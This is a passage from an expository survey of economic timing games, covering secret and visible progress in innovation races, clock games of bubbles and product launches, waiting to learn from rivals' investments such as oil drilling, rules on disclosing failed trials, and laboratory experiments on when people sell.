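All these models assume that progress is either secret or visible, but firms often have a choice. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that divide their resources between developing a product directly and looking for a new technology that would speed up its development. A firm that finds the technology can disclose it or keep it secret. Kim and Poggi find that very large rewards for winning the race discourage disclosure. So does strong protection for prior use, the right of a firm that was already using a technology in secret to go on using it after someone else patents it. When a firm conceals its breakthrough, rivals cannot build on it, and innovation as a whole slows down. This would happen even if secrecy made nobody more or less afraid of losing.

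A firm may also be unsure whether the race is worth winning. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* models two players who can pay for information about an unknown state of the world before choosing irreversibly between a safe and a risky action. The risky action yields more than the safe one only if the state is good, and it yields more to whoever takes it first. Neither player sees what the other has investigated or done, so the move is silent too.

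One player's investigation can encourage or discourage the other's, depending on what both initially believed. This is plausibly because investigation changes the behaviour of optimists and pessimists in opposite ways. An optimistic rival would otherwise take the risky action immediately, so if it stops to investigate, the other player has more time to investigate too. A pessimistic rival would otherwise choose the safe action, so it becomes a threat only if it investigates and likes what it finds. When the players are uncertain enough at the start, there can be several equilibria in which they stop investigating at random times. How carefully each player checks before acting then depends partly on how carefully it expects the other to check, which it cannot observe.

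## Clock games: acting on signals that arrive at different times

In the races above, each player had private information only about its own idea, its ability or the quality of its invention. In a clock game, all players want to know whether the time to act has come, and they find out at different moments. A player who has just found out doesn't know whether it is among the first or the last.

### Riding a bubble

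The idea comes from a puzzle about financial markets. In standard theory, a share price can't stay far above the company's value, because professional traders who notice the gap will sell. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) describes a market in which the professionals all know the price is too high and together own enough shares to bring it down, yet hold on to them.

In their model, over-optimistic buyers push the price up at a constant rate. The company's true value keeps pace until a random date and then falls behind, so a bubble starts to grow. The professionals learn of the bubble one after another, at an even rate, over a fixed period. The bubble bursts when a certain fraction of them have sold, or when it reaches a maximum age. Those who sold before the burst received the high price, and the rest are left with shares worth only the true value.

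A trader who holds on for another week gains that week's growth but risks a crash that would erase the bubble's share of the price. The trader should therefore sell when the hazard rate of a crash, multiplied by that share, equals the growth rate minus the interest rate.

For example, suppose the price rises by 2% a week, the interest rate is zero, and each week there is a 1% chance that the true value stops growing. Every professional hears the news within 50 weeks, and the bubble bursts once 90% of them have sold. In equilibrium, each sells 19.5 weeks after hearing. Since 90% have heard by week 45, the bubble bursts after 64.5 weeks, more than 14 weeks after the last professional heard. By then the bubble makes up 72% of the price.

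Abreu and Brunnermeier see this kind of market timing in the internet bubble of the late 1990s. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew technology shares were overvalued but kept them. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said afterwards.

### The same game with a few players

Abreu and Brunnermeier's traders are so numerous that no single one matters. *Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008) replaces them with a small number of players, *I*, competing for a smaller number of places, *K*. The payoff to moving grows at a rate *g*. At an unknown date, which arrives at a hazard rate *λ*, the payoff to being left out stops growing. Each player receives a signal of this at a random time within a window of length *η* after that date, and its clock starts then. The first *K* players to move get the payoff available when they moved. The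 game then ends, and the others get the lower payoff, fixed at its level on the unknown date.

Suppose that A and B each own a large block of shares, and that a single sale is now enough to burst the bubble, so only one of them can sell before the price falls. The other numbers stay the same, and neither can see the other's plans.

If both wait equally long after hearing, A can calculate the risk of delaying its sale by another week, which would raise the price by 2%. B will sell during that week only if B heard within a week after A. Before A takes into account that B hasn't sold, the chance of that is 2%, and the chance that B heard later than A is 46%, which is below half because the bubble is more likely to have started early in the possible range than late. B would already have sold if it had heard first, so A knows that B heard later. The hazard rate is therefore 2% divided by 0.46,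 or 4.4% a week.

If B sells first, A loses all the growth since the bubble began, which averages 39% of the price when A first hears of the bubble. The chance that B sells while A waits is 4.4%, so the expected loss from waiting is 1.7%. This is less than the 2% that A gains by waiting, so A holds on. After 5.7 weeks, the growth A could lose has risen to an average of 46% of the price, the expected loss from waiting reaches 2%, and A sells.

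The hazard rate is the same whenever A hears, so every player waits for the same length of time. Brunnermeier and Morgan solve the general game by treating it as an auction, in which the *K* lowest bidders receive what they bid and a longer wait is a higher bid. The wait is

*τ* = (1/*g*) × ln[*λ*Φ(*K*, *I*, *η*(*λ* − *g*)) / (*g* − (*g* − *λ*)Φ(*K*, *I*, *ηλ*))].

Here Φ is the Kummer function, defined by the series

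Φ(*a*, *b*, *x*) = 1 + (*a*/*b*)*x* + (*a*(*a* + 1))/(*b*(*b* + 1)) × *x*²/2 + …

With two players and one place, Φ(1, 2, *x*) is (*e*^*x* − 1)/*x*. In the example, the two values are 0.787 and 1.297, and the fraction in square brackets is 1.12. A therefore sells when the price has risen 12% since the news, which takes 5.7 weeks.

The formula holds only if *g* is larger than *λ* and the window isn't too wide. In the two-player example, if news could take more than about 126 weeks to arrive, A would sell before hearing anything, for fear of hearing late.

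### A shared secret and private progress

In a clock game, A's own signal is evidence about B. When A receives it, A learns that the hidden date has passed, and therefore that B either knows already or will know within 50 weeks. A has to guess only which of them heard first, not how capable B is or how far B has got. By contrast, in Bobtcheff and Mariotti's market, A's discovery of the opportunity isn't evidence about whether B has discovered it too, and in Hopenhayn and Squintani's race, B's progress doesn't affect how good A's invention is.

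This also changes what a move reveals. When a firm patents in Hopenhayn and Squintani's race, its rival learns how good the firm's invention was, but the race is already over. In a clock game with several places, the other players can use what they learn from the first move in their own decisions.

### Known to everyone, but not known to be known

Leaving selling aside, suppose the bubble starts in week 100, A hears in week 110 and B hears in week 140. From week 140 both know. But A can't be sure until week 160 that B knows, because the news can take up to 50 weeks to arrive and, as far as A can tell, the bubble may have started as late as week 110. A can't be sure until week 210 that B knows that A knows.

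The same thing happens with many traders. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bubbles and Crashes*, gives an example with a 50-week window. All traders know of the bubble after 50 weeks, and all know that all know after 100. Each further step takes another 50 weeks, so the bubble never becomes common knowledge while it lasts.

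If the date when the bubble started were common knowledge, the bubble couldn't grow. Every trader would know its last possible day and would try to sell just before the others, which would push the selling date back to the start.

When traders hear the news at different times, they still start to undercut one another, but the undercutting doesn't go as far. Suppose again that 90% must sell to burst the bubble, and that it can last at most 100 weeks. A trader who has just heard the news knows that the bubble is at most 50 weeks old. If nobody else ever sold, the trader could safely hold for another 50 weeks before selling. But if everyone did that, the bubble would burst after 95 weeks, so it would be safe to hold for only 45. The next rounds of reasoning give 40, 35 and 30 weeks. After that the steps get smaller, and the holding time stops falling at 19.5 weeks.

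They stop because a younger bubble makes up less of the price. A trader caught in an earlier crash loses less, and so will accept some risk of one for another week of growth. Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that the traders are better off for failing to coordinate, because they profit from optimistic buyers, who keep overpaying for longer.

### How the wait depends on the window

Brunnermeier and Morgan prove that players wait longer when the window is wider or there are more places, and wait less when there are more players. The table gives the wait after a signal, in weeks, with *g* at 2% and *λ* at 1%.

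| | 25-week window | 50-week window | 90-week window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, one place | 1.2 | 5.7 | 27.8 |
| Six players, one place | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Six players, three places | 1.0 | 4.8 | 22.9 |

If A knew exactly when B had received its signal, A could sell just before B, and B could do the same to A. A wider window for the signals to arrive makes this timing harder. With two players, widening the window from 50 to 90 weeks lowers the hazard rate of B selling from 4.4% to 2.6% a week, so A waits until selling second would cost 77% of the price. If both signals arrived at the same instant, both players would sell immediately.

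The number of players also matters. If the six players with three places became a large crowd with places for half of it, the wait in the 90-week window would fall from 22.9 to 19.5 weeks. This equals the wait in the market where 90% must sell and the window is 50 weeks, because in a large crowd the share and the window affect the wait only through their product, which is 45 weeks in both cases.

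Traders may also be able to synchronize on public events that have nothing to do with the company's value but that they treat as a cue to sell. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, only traders who have known of the bubble for some time watch for such cues. If enough of them sell, the bubble bursts. If too few do, everyone learns that the bubble must be fairly young, and even traders who had sold before the event buy their shares back, which strengthens the bubble for a while. A predictable date, such as a Friday the 13th, has no effect in the model because traders have already taken it into account.

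### When players see each other move

Suppose now that six traders compete for three places at the high price and each sale is visible. Nobody sells before hearing of the bubble, so the other five learn from the first sale that it exists, even those who had not heard yet. Each also learns that the others know. Two places are left, and a trader who waited even briefly would lose out to those who didn't. All five therefore sell immediately, and each has a 40% chance of getting the high price.

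This makes being beaten to the first sale less costly, because a trader still has that 40% chance. But a sale by any other trader now matters, whereas before only the third sale did. A trader sells when the hazard rate of a sale by any of the others, multiplied by the 60% chance of missing out and by the expected loss, equals 2% a week.

| | Wait after hearing | First sale | Third sale |
|---|---|---|---|
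| 50-week window, hidden moves | 4.8 | 12.0 | 26.3 |
| 50-week window, visible moves | 7.7 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 90-week window, hidden moves | 22.9 | 35.8 | 61.5 |
| 90-week window, visible moves | 18.5 | 31.3 | 31.3 |

The last two columns give the average number of weeks since the bubble began. When sellers can see each other's moves, the first sale comes later if the window is 50 weeks and earlier if it is 90 weeks. The third sale comes much earlier in both cases, because the second and third sellers no longer wait for their own clocks.

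Brunnermeier and Morgan also find that visibility can lengthen or shorten the first wait, depending on the window. But their simplified formula for this wait doesn't match the equation it comes from. For the last row of the table, it gives about 14 weeks instead of 18.5.

When there are very many players and moves are visible, the first wait shrinks to zero, because someone is always about to move. So whether or not moves are visible, a few large players who receive their signals at well-separated times are most likely to delay acting on them. In Brunnermeier and Morgan's laboratory version of the game, players bunched together after the first visible sale, though less tightly than the theory predicts.

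### Does the model fit a product launch?

An earlier version of *Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2006) begins with product launches. The Diamond Rio, an early portable music player, led its market at first but never won over most consumers. Apple's iPod displaced it, helped by smaller hard drives and a deal to sell digital music legally. Many similar players followed but took few sales from Apple.

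Parts of this story fit the model well. Hard drives became small enough for everyone at about the same time, but each firm could discover this sooner or later than its rivals. Only a few products could succeed. Waiting made a product better or cheaper, and a firm that had noticed the opportunity didn't know who else had.

The payoffs in a clock game fit product launches less well. Each successful mover gets the payoff available when it moved, and that payoff keeps growing, so the earliest earns the least. This is reasonable for a pioneer who has to teach customers what the product is for, but not for a firm that earns high profits while it has the market to itself, as the first adopter does in Reinganum's model. A trader who has sold also keeps the money whatever happens next, whereas the Rio lost its lead after its launch.

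The prediction that everyone follows at once depends on everyone being able to move at once. A trader can sell in seconds, but a firm that sees a rival's launch may need a year or more to develop its own product. Brunnermeier and Morgan acknowledge that rivals may see launches only with a lag because of development time. Their prediction is more plausible for firms that are holding back a finished product, for instance until costs fall further. A launch by one of these firms could set off several others within weeks, even if each firm had been waiting for months.

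Brunnermeier and Morgan note that the model also leaves out product quality. When quality depends on a firm's own work, a rival's progress is private in the sense of the previous section, so a firm has to guess both whether its rival has noticed the opportunity and how far the rival has got. If firm A learns that firm B noticed much later, A can wait longer, unless B also works faster.

A trader's signal is always correct and the gain from selling at the current price is certain, but a firm is rarely sure that customers want its product. *De-synchronized clocks in preemption games with risky prospects* (Barbos, 2013) studies players who learn of a risky investment at different times. They gain information by waiting, but risk losing the advantage of moving first. If a rival's launch shows whether customers are interested, a firm that sees it may have a reason to hold back.

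Finally, every player in a clock game knows how many rivals there are and how wide the window is. Firms have to estimate both, and a wrong estimate can be expensive. Suppose that news in the two-player example reaches both sides within 25 weeks and B knows this, but A thinks it can take up to 50. A then waits 5.7 weeks after its signal and B waits 1.2. B sells first about two thirds of the time, although A is just as likely to have heard first.

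## Waiting to learn from a rival's move

A trader in a clock game who sees the first sale rushes to follow, because fewer places are left. A visible move can also cause delay. If a launch shows whether customers want a product, each firm would like the other to launch first.

Suppose firms A and B can each invest in a project that costs 1 million and pays 3 million with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise. The two projects succeed or fail together. A million received one period later is worth 0.9 million now. If one firm invests, the other sees this and learns the result a period later.

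Investing now is worth 3/2 − 1 = 0.5 million. If B invests now, A can wait a period and invest only if B succeeds. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 1/2 × 2 = 0.9 million to A. Each firm would rather go second, but if both wait, a period passes and neither learns anything.

In one equilibrium A invests now and B waits, and in another they swap roles. Firms that cannot settle who goes first have to randomize. Let *q* be the probability that B invests in any period if nobody has invested yet. If A waits, it gets 0.9 million with probability *q*, and otherwise faces the same choice a period later, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 million. A is indifferent when

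0.9*q* + 0.45(1 − *q*) = 0.5,

which gives *q* = 1/9. The chance that at least one firm invests in a given period is 1 − (8/9)², or about 21%, so on average about 3.8 idle periods pass before the first investment.

If the firms could see neither the investment nor the result, waiting would only reduce the project's value from 0.5 to 0.45 million, and both would invest immediately. Visibility causes the whole delay, yet each firm expects 0.5 million with or without it. When the first investment comes, the firms together expect about 1.38 million, because the follower usually avoids a bad project. Discounted to the start, this is worth exactly 1 million, so the delay cancels the entire gain from learning. If they could agree that one would invest immediately and the other would follow, they would together expect 1.4 million.

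Faster news does not shorten the wait. If results arrived ten times as quickly, each firm would invest with a probability of about 1% in each of the shorter periods, and the first investment would come after about 46 of them, or 4.6 of the original ones. Each firm would lose less by waiting one period for news, so it would be willing to wait even if its rival were less likely to invest in that period.

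### Drilling for oil

Oil companies face this problem when they lease neighbouring tracts, because one company's well shows the others whether the area is likely to contain oil. In *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, Hendricks and Porter studied 2,255 leases that the US government sold in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1979. A company that had not started drilling within five years lost its lease.

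Their model of two neighbouring leases has the same indifference condition as the example. If *V* is the value of drilling now, *W* the value of drilling after seeing the neighbour's result, and *β* the discount factor, each company drills in a given period with probability

*q* = (1 − *β*)*V* / (*β*(*W* − *V*)).

A well took about three months to drill, so a period is a quarter and *β* is about 0.99. Drilled tracts earned an average profit of 3.65 million dollars. A well cost about 1.5 million and was dry half the time, so a neighbour's result saved about 0.75 million on average. These figures give a *q* of about 5% a quarter. In the last quarter of the lease, neither company can gain by waiting, so both drill if neither has drilled yet. The chance that both wait that long is about 15%.

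In the data, the share of undrilled tracts on which companies began drilling each quarter fell until the third year, then rose to a peak in the final quarter. Companies never drilled 24.3% of the tracts. The model predicts about 25%, because one of two neighbours drills first and the other gives up if that well is dry.

The model predicts a steady drilling rate until the deadline, not a falling one. Hendricks and Porter point out that, over time, more of the remaining undrilled tracts are ones that were never worth drilling. The rush at the end is harder to explain if companies were cooperating, since they could have drilled in sequence and finished early. Drilling continued into the fifth year in most areas with more than ten leases, but it ended sooner in about 65% of the smaller groups, so small groups of neighbours may have coordinated.

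In the first year, companies were more likely to drill the tracts for which they had bid most. Later, their own bids mattered less and the results of nearby wells mattered more. Some evidence also suggests that drilling was delayed less where one company held most of the leases. Such a company can use the result of its first well on its other tracts, so it has a reason to drill even if its neighbours do not.

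In *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, Hodgson (2024) estimates that the industry's surplus would rise by 52% if companies had no incentive to wait for each other's wells, and by 24% if information flowed perfectly between them. Stronger rights to keep well data private lead companies to explore more, but slow the industry's learning from the wells it drills.

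### When the move itself is informative

A firm can learn from a rival's investment before anyone knows the result, if the rival knew something when it invested. The Ohio State University lecture notes *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* explain the model that Chamley and Gale published under that title in 1994. In a recession, some firms find a risky but promising opportunity, and each firm knows only whether it has found one itself. The more firms have found one, the more likely the economy has recovered and investment will be profitable.

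Suppose two firms are deciding whether to invest, and the economy has recovered with probability 1/2. Each firm finds an opportunity with probability 3/4 if the economy has recovered and 1/4 if it has not. Investing costs 6 million and pays 10 million in a recovery and nothing otherwise. A firm with an opportunity thinks there is a 75% chance of a recovery, so its expected profit from investing now is 1.5 million. If it knew that the other firm had also found an opportunity, the chance would be 90% and its expected profit would be 3 million. If it knew that the other firm had not, the chance would be 50% and it would expect to lose 1 million.

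With a discount factor of 0.9, a firm with an opportunity invests immediately with probability 8/9. If A waits and sees B invest, A invests too. If B does nothing, A's estimate of the chance that B has an opportunity falls from 62.5% to about 16%, and A gives up for good. If both have an opportunity and both wait, neither ever invests. Here too, A's expected payoff is 1.5 million, the same as if it could not see B.

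With many firms, each becomes very unlikely to invest in any one period, and the overall rate of investment does not depend on the number of firms. Investment starts slowly, then either surges or collapses once enough firms have invested to show how common opportunities are. If firms are very patient, they almost never invest in a bad economy, but investment can still collapse in a good one.

Firms may also leave the research to others. In *Strategic investment evaluation* (Kirpalani and Madsen, 2023), two firms decide how quickly to investigate a project privately and when to invest publicly. The model has several equilibria, and the firms behave differently from each other in the one with the highest combined payoff.

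### Too much drilling and too little

Oil companies learn from a neighbour's decision to drill and from the result. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric information, information externalities, and efficiency*, model two companies with neighbouring leases and two periods in which to drill. Each has done a seismic survey that the other cannot see. In the symmetric equilibrium, a company drills in the first period if its survey is good enough, and otherwise waits.

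If both surveys are good, both companies drill at once, although one of them could have waited for the other's result. If one survey is good and the other very bad, the company with the good one may drill where it would not have drilled had it seen both.

If both surveys are moderately encouraging, both companies wait. Each then infers from the other's inactivity that the other's survey was poor, and both may let their leases expire, even though the two surveys together would have justified drilling. Hendricks and Kovenock argue that this failure is common, because most tracts contain no oil and companies start out pessimistic.

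Bargaining between the companies can cure underinvestment but leaves some overinvestment. Hendricks and Kovenock consider a case in which one company's lease lasts longer, so that company can drill second if the two fail to agree. It offers to buy the other lease and can show the seller its survey. A good survey would raise the seller's price, so the buyer has a reason to conceal it. In one equilibrium the buyer reveals nothing and offers almost nothing. The seller accepts if it would not have drilled, and otherwise drills, sometimes when it should not. If companies could not sell their leases, the one with the right to drill second would reveal its survey, but it could not buy the other lease and plan both wells together.

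### Who goes first when going second is better

Jensen, in *Innovative leadership*, studies new products whose demand everyone can observe once any firm has launched. He assumes that firms decide in a fixed order in each period, and finds that the first firm in the order may let others launch before it. Suppose there are three firms and, after one successful launch, the market has room for one more product. The first firm in the order can wait safely because it will have first claim on the remaining place. A firm further back has no such guarantee, so it has more reason to launch now.

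More optimism about demand can also reduce the number of early launches. If firms are more confident initially, good sales in the first period may attract an extra competitor in the second, which lowers the expected profit from launching early.

A second mover can also gain without learning anything from its rival. *Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models a technology that keeps improving and that each firm can market once. One firm may enter early with a basic product and have the market to itself for a time, while the other keeps developing and eventually earns more with a better product. The early firm cannot take the more profitable role just by waiting, because its rival is prepared to wait longer. In one worked case, one firm waits if customers differ enough in what they will pay for quality, because the firms can then sell very different products. Otherwise,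 both race to be first.

In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023), the second entrant has a cost advantage. At some levels of demand, both firms wait, each hoping to be second. Once one has entered, the other follows immediately only if demand is very high.

### Learning against being first

In most markets, a firm that waits for its rival's result also loses something by waiting. In the first example, suppose a firm that invests after its rival earns *d* million less from a successful project, perhaps because some customers have already signed contracts with the rival. If both invest in the same period, neither has this loss.

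Following its rival lets A avoid a loss of 1 million half the time, which is worth 0.45 million after discounting. But starting a period later costs A 0.05 million, and losing customers costs it 0.45*d* million. Being second is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.45*d* million, compared with 0.5 million for investing now.

| Loss from being late, *d* (millions) | Value of following (millions) | Chance that each firm invests per period | Expected idle periods |
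|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 11% | 3.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 15% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 22% | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 44% | 0.4 |
| 0.89 or more | 0.50 or less | 100% | 0 |

Being able to see a rival's move delays investment when the information is worth more than the loss from moving second, including the loss from starting later. In this example, the firms wait if *d* is below about 0.89 million. Above that, both invest immediately, as they would if they couldn't see each other's moves.

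They cannot invest earlier than that, so visibility never speeds up investment in this example. It can when firms have another reason to wait, such as the falling cost of adoption in Fudenberg and Tirole's game.

### Should firms have to disclose failures?

Firms also learn from their own tests, and can quietly abandon a project if the tests go badly. Drug companies have to report their clinical trials, whereas scientists rarely publish failed experiments. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger 2021) studies how drug companies respond to news of rivals' failures. According to MIT Sloan's *How can companies learn from competitors’ R&D failures?*, a company is more likely to drop a project that uses technology similar to the failed drug's than one that only targets a similar market. A rival's failure leaves more room in the market, but the bad news about the technology seems to matter more.

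In 2015 the World Health Organization called on researchers to publish negative as well as positive results. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) asks whether such rules help when firms are racing to be first. In the model, only the first firm to invest can profit, and only if the project is good. A firm's tests can fail only if the project is bad, so the firm becomes more confident the longer it goes without a failure. Rivals always see an investment, but see a failure only if the firm discloses it.

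Suppose there are two firms, and the project costs 6 million. It pays 10 million if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and the initial probability that it is good is 1/2. If the project is bad, each firm's tests reveal this at a hazard rate of 20% a year. Investing breaks even when the probability that the project is good reaches 60%.

If the firms disclose all failures, each in effect has two sets of tests. They reach 60% after 1.0 years, and both try to invest then, since either would pre-empt a rival that waited longer. If the firms disclose nothing, a firm relying on its own tests reaches 60% only after 2.0 years. By then it also has to consider why its rival has not invested. The rival may have found a failure and dropped out, so being first to invest is a bad sign about the project, a form of the winner's curse. The firms respond by spreading out their investment dates, and on average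 the first investment in a good project comes after 3.4 years.

Disclosure therefore brings investment forward by more than two years, but the firms earn nothing on average with or without it, because they invest as soon as they expect to break even. They invest in two thirds of bad projects either way, because with disclosure they learn faster but act sooner. Bobtcheff and colleagues prove that the firms' profits and the share of bad projects that attract investment are the same for any number of identical firms and any rate of disclosure.

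This changes if society values the outcomes differently than the firms do. If success brings wide benefits, earlier investment is better, and a disclosure rule helps. If failures also harm outsiders, the average investment may do more harm than good, and secrecy is better because it postpones the harm.

Disclosure would also help if a regulator could choose when the firms invest but could not make them share their test results. With interest at 10% a year, the regulator would wait 10.4 years if failures were secret, and the project would be worth 0.46 million. If failures were public, it would wait 5.0 years, and the project would be worth 0.97 million. When the firms compete, they lose this gain by racing to invest.

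### When one firm discloses more than the other

Bobtcheff and colleagues find that when firms disclose at different rates, disclosure can raise or lower the firms' combined profit. Suppose B discloses every failure and A discloses none. A learns from both sets of tests, while B has only its own and cannot break even before 2.0 years. A can safely wait until then, by which time it thinks the project has a 69% chance of being good. Ignoring interest, A expects to earn 0.67 million and B nothing. Requiring both firms to disclose everything would eliminate this profit.

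The effect of a rule that raises both firms' disclosure rates by the same amount is less clear. Suppose the rates rise from 0% and 50% to 50% and 100%. If the winner takes everything, the firms' combined profit falls from 0.33 to 0.27 million, because the more secretive firm loses some of its protection from being preempted. If instead the second firm also earns 2 million when the project is good, each firm can expect 1 million just by waiting for the other, and their combined profit beyond those amounts rises from 0.33 to 0.37 million. Without the rule, the firms would be in less of a hurry and would wait so long that both would usually have discovered a bad project for themselves, so the secretive firm's extra information would be worth little. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that policy should first make the race less winner-take-all, and only then promote disclosure.

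A government could also pay firms for each failure they disclose. In the winner-take-all example, the best payment is 0.67 million. Each firm then commits to disclosing either everything or nothing, with equal probability, so exactly one of them discloses half the time. A much larger payment would lead both to disclose, and neither would have an advantage. This result depends on firms publicly committing to a policy before their tests begin, an assumption that Bobtcheff and colleagues call restrictive. A firm that could decide after finding a failure would always disclose it and take the payment.

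### What a rival's silence suggests

In this race, secrecy slows firms down because a rival that has not invested may have found a flaw that affects both. If each firm's tests concern only its own costs, secrecy can instead speed them up. *Learning and Collusion in New Markets with Uncertain Entry Costs* (Bloch, Fabrizi and Lippert, 2011) models two firms that gradually learn their own, unrelated costs of entering a market. A firm enters as soon as it learns that its cost is low and drops out if it learns that its cost is high.

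Suppose that entry costs either 1 million or 13 million with equal probability, and each firm learns its cost at a hazard rate of 40% a year. The market is worth 10 million to a single firm, or 4 million to each of two firms, and the interest rate is 10%. If each firm can see what the other has learned, neither enters until it knows that its own cost is low. If they cannot, a firm that sees no entry thinks it increasingly likely that its rival has dropped out. After about 1.3 years it thinks there is a 25% chance of this. Being first is then as good as being second, and one of the firms enters without knowing its cost.

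Bloch and colleagues contrast this with Hopenhayn and Squintani's race, in which secrecy slows firms down. In that race, a firm can only learn that its rival has made progress, whereas in Bloch and colleagues' model, if nobody has entered, a firm can only learn that its rival has dropped out, which makes entering look better. But a firm that knew its rival had dropped out would wait to learn its own cost, because waiting would be worth 3.6 million and entering immediately would be worth 3 million. A firm that doesn't know enters early because its rival may still be in the race and about to do the same.

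## What players do in laboratory timing games

The theory so far assumes that players work out the best date exactly and expect their rivals to do the same. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have had people play timing games on computers to see how closely they follow the theory. Most of these experiments do not vary what players can see of one another. Brunnermeier and Morgan did so in a laboratory version of their clock game, and believed they were the first.

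### Six traders and three places

They ran 16 sessions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2003, each with 12 students, who normally played 45 rounds. In each round, a computer sorted the students into two random groups of six and gave everyone an asset to sell. The price started at 1 unit and rose by 2% every half second. Each half second, there was a 1% chance that the asset's true value would stop growing, and each student later received a message that this had happened. The first three students in a group to sell got the price at which they sold. The third sale ended the round, and the other three students got the true value. At 50 units to the dollar, the students earned $15.16 on average, or about 34 cents a round.

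In six sessions, the messages reached the traders at random times within a window of 90 half-second periods, and nobody could see the others sell. In another six, the window was 50 periods. In the last four, it was 90 periods again, but every trader's screen showed each sale.

In pilot sessions, students listened for mouse clicks to tell when others were selling. To keep sales hidden, Brunnermeier and Morgan had students sell by moving the pointer into a box without clicking. Some students did this by accident, so in the sessions with the long window the researchers discarded sales from the first ten periods of a round. They also analysed only the last 25 rounds, because play varied a lot while the students were learning.

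The table gives the theoretical prediction followed by the measured average, in periods. For visible sales, the first two predictions come from Brunnermeier and Morgan's equation rather than the simplified formula they used, which gives 14 and 28.

| | 90-period window, hidden sales | 50-period window, hidden sales | 90-period window, visible sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seller's wait after the message | 23 / 7.0 | 5 / 4.0 | 18 / 6.6 |
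| Time from the end of growth to the third sale | 62 / 43.3 | 26 / 26.5 | 32 / 32.3 |
| Gap between first and second sale | 13 / 23.5 | 7 / 18.6 | 1 / 4.2 |
| Gap between second and third sale | 13 / 15.5 | 7 / 8.7 | 1 / 1.9 |

The traders sold sooner when the messages came closer together, as the theory predicts. The average wait fell from 7.0 to 4.0 periods for the first seller, from 10.1 to 5.3 for the second and from 12.3 to 6.7 for the third. These differences are statistically significant even if each session counts as a single observation. The third sale came almost exactly when predicted with the short window but much earlier than predicted with the long one, so shortening the window brought it forward by 17 periods, about half the predicted change.

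The measured waits understate how long the students were willing to wait, because three traders in each round never sold and nobody knows how long they would have waited. Brunnermeier and Morgan used a statistical correction for this and estimated average waits of 17.3 periods with the long window and 11.0 with the short one. Students with the long window still waited less than the predicted 23 periods, but those with the short window waited about twice as long as the predicted 5. Brunnermeier and Morgan report that the difference between the two estimates is significant at the 1% level, but the standard errors they print, 5.3 and 7.5, are too large for that.

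### What changed when traders could see each other sell

With the 90-period window, the third sale came 11 periods earlier when sales were visible than when they were hidden. Almost all of the change in behaviour came after the first sale. The gap between the first and second sales was about 12 seconds when sales were hidden and about two seconds when they were visible. The gap between the second and third fell from about 8 seconds to about one.

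In theory, the others should sell within half a second. A likely reason they took longer is that they didn't fully trust the first sale. Slow reactions don't explain the delay, since people of college age respond to a light in about a fifth of a second. Brunnermeier and Morgan estimate that the first seller sold before the message arrived in roughly three rounds in ten. If the true value is still growing, it will end up above the current price, so a trader who follows a mistaken sale gets less than one who holds on and misses the sale. A trader who has had no message therefore has a reason to hesitate. The model rules this out by assuming that nobody sells too early.

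The first seller waited almost as long when sales were visible (6.6 periods) as when they were hidden (7.0). In theory, visibility should have shortened the wait by about a fifth, or 1.4 periods. Ten sessions are too few to detect a difference that small reliably. The experiment shows that people follow a visible move quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether visibility changes when they make the first move.

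The students also departed from the theory in a way unrelated to visibility. In equilibrium, a trader waits the same time after the message no matter when it arrives. In the laboratory, the longer the true value grew, the less time traders waited. With the long window and hidden sales, an extra 100 periods of growth shortened the first seller's wait by about 7 periods and the third seller's by about 13. It also made traders more likely to sell before any message came. Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest that some students sold once the price had reached a level that satisfied them. They may instead have disliked risking larger sums, since the price was worth about 9 cents after 75 periods and 39 cents after 150.

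### Deciding live and deciding in advance

In *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments*, Kang, Ray and Camerer (2010) repeated the clock game at Caltech with two groups of subjects, using Brunnermeier and Morgan's software. They too found that people sold sooner than predicted and waited less time the later the message arrived. With practice, the waits moved towards the prediction.

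In another version of the experiment, subjects committed to their selling decisions in advance. They sold later than subjects who played live and watched the price rise.

In theory, choosing a selling date in advance is the same game as deciding during the round without seeing other traders' sales. A trader who decides during the round learns only that it has not ended, and the trader's plan already allows for that. Economists rely on this equivalence when they model silent moves as dates fixed in advance.

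If people act sooner when they decide live, fixed-date models will predict moves that are too late, even when no news arrives during the game. A firm that keeps its launch plans secret but can still change them may launch earlier than one that has signed a contract for the date. Players can react to visible moves only in live play, so if an experiment compares visible moves with hidden moves fixed in advance, any difference could come from the format rather than from visibility. Brunnermeier and Morgan avoided this by running both versions live.

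Kang and colleagues attribute the haste to anxiety that builds after the message arrives. A model that combines this anxiety with learning reproduces all three patterns: waits that are too short, shorter waits after late messages and shorter waits in live play. In *Measured Anxiety Affects Choices in Experimental "Clock" Games*, Kang and Camerer (2018) later measured skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. They again found shorter waits in live play, and these were associated with measured anxiety. This does not show that anxiety caused the early sales, because something else, such as a high price, could make people both sweat more and sell sooner.

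Whatever the cause, selling early reduces the group's total earnings. If everyone sells ten periods sooner, the three sellers get a price about 18% lower, and the other three get the same true value as before. Being able to commit to a longer wait could help the whole group if everyone did it.

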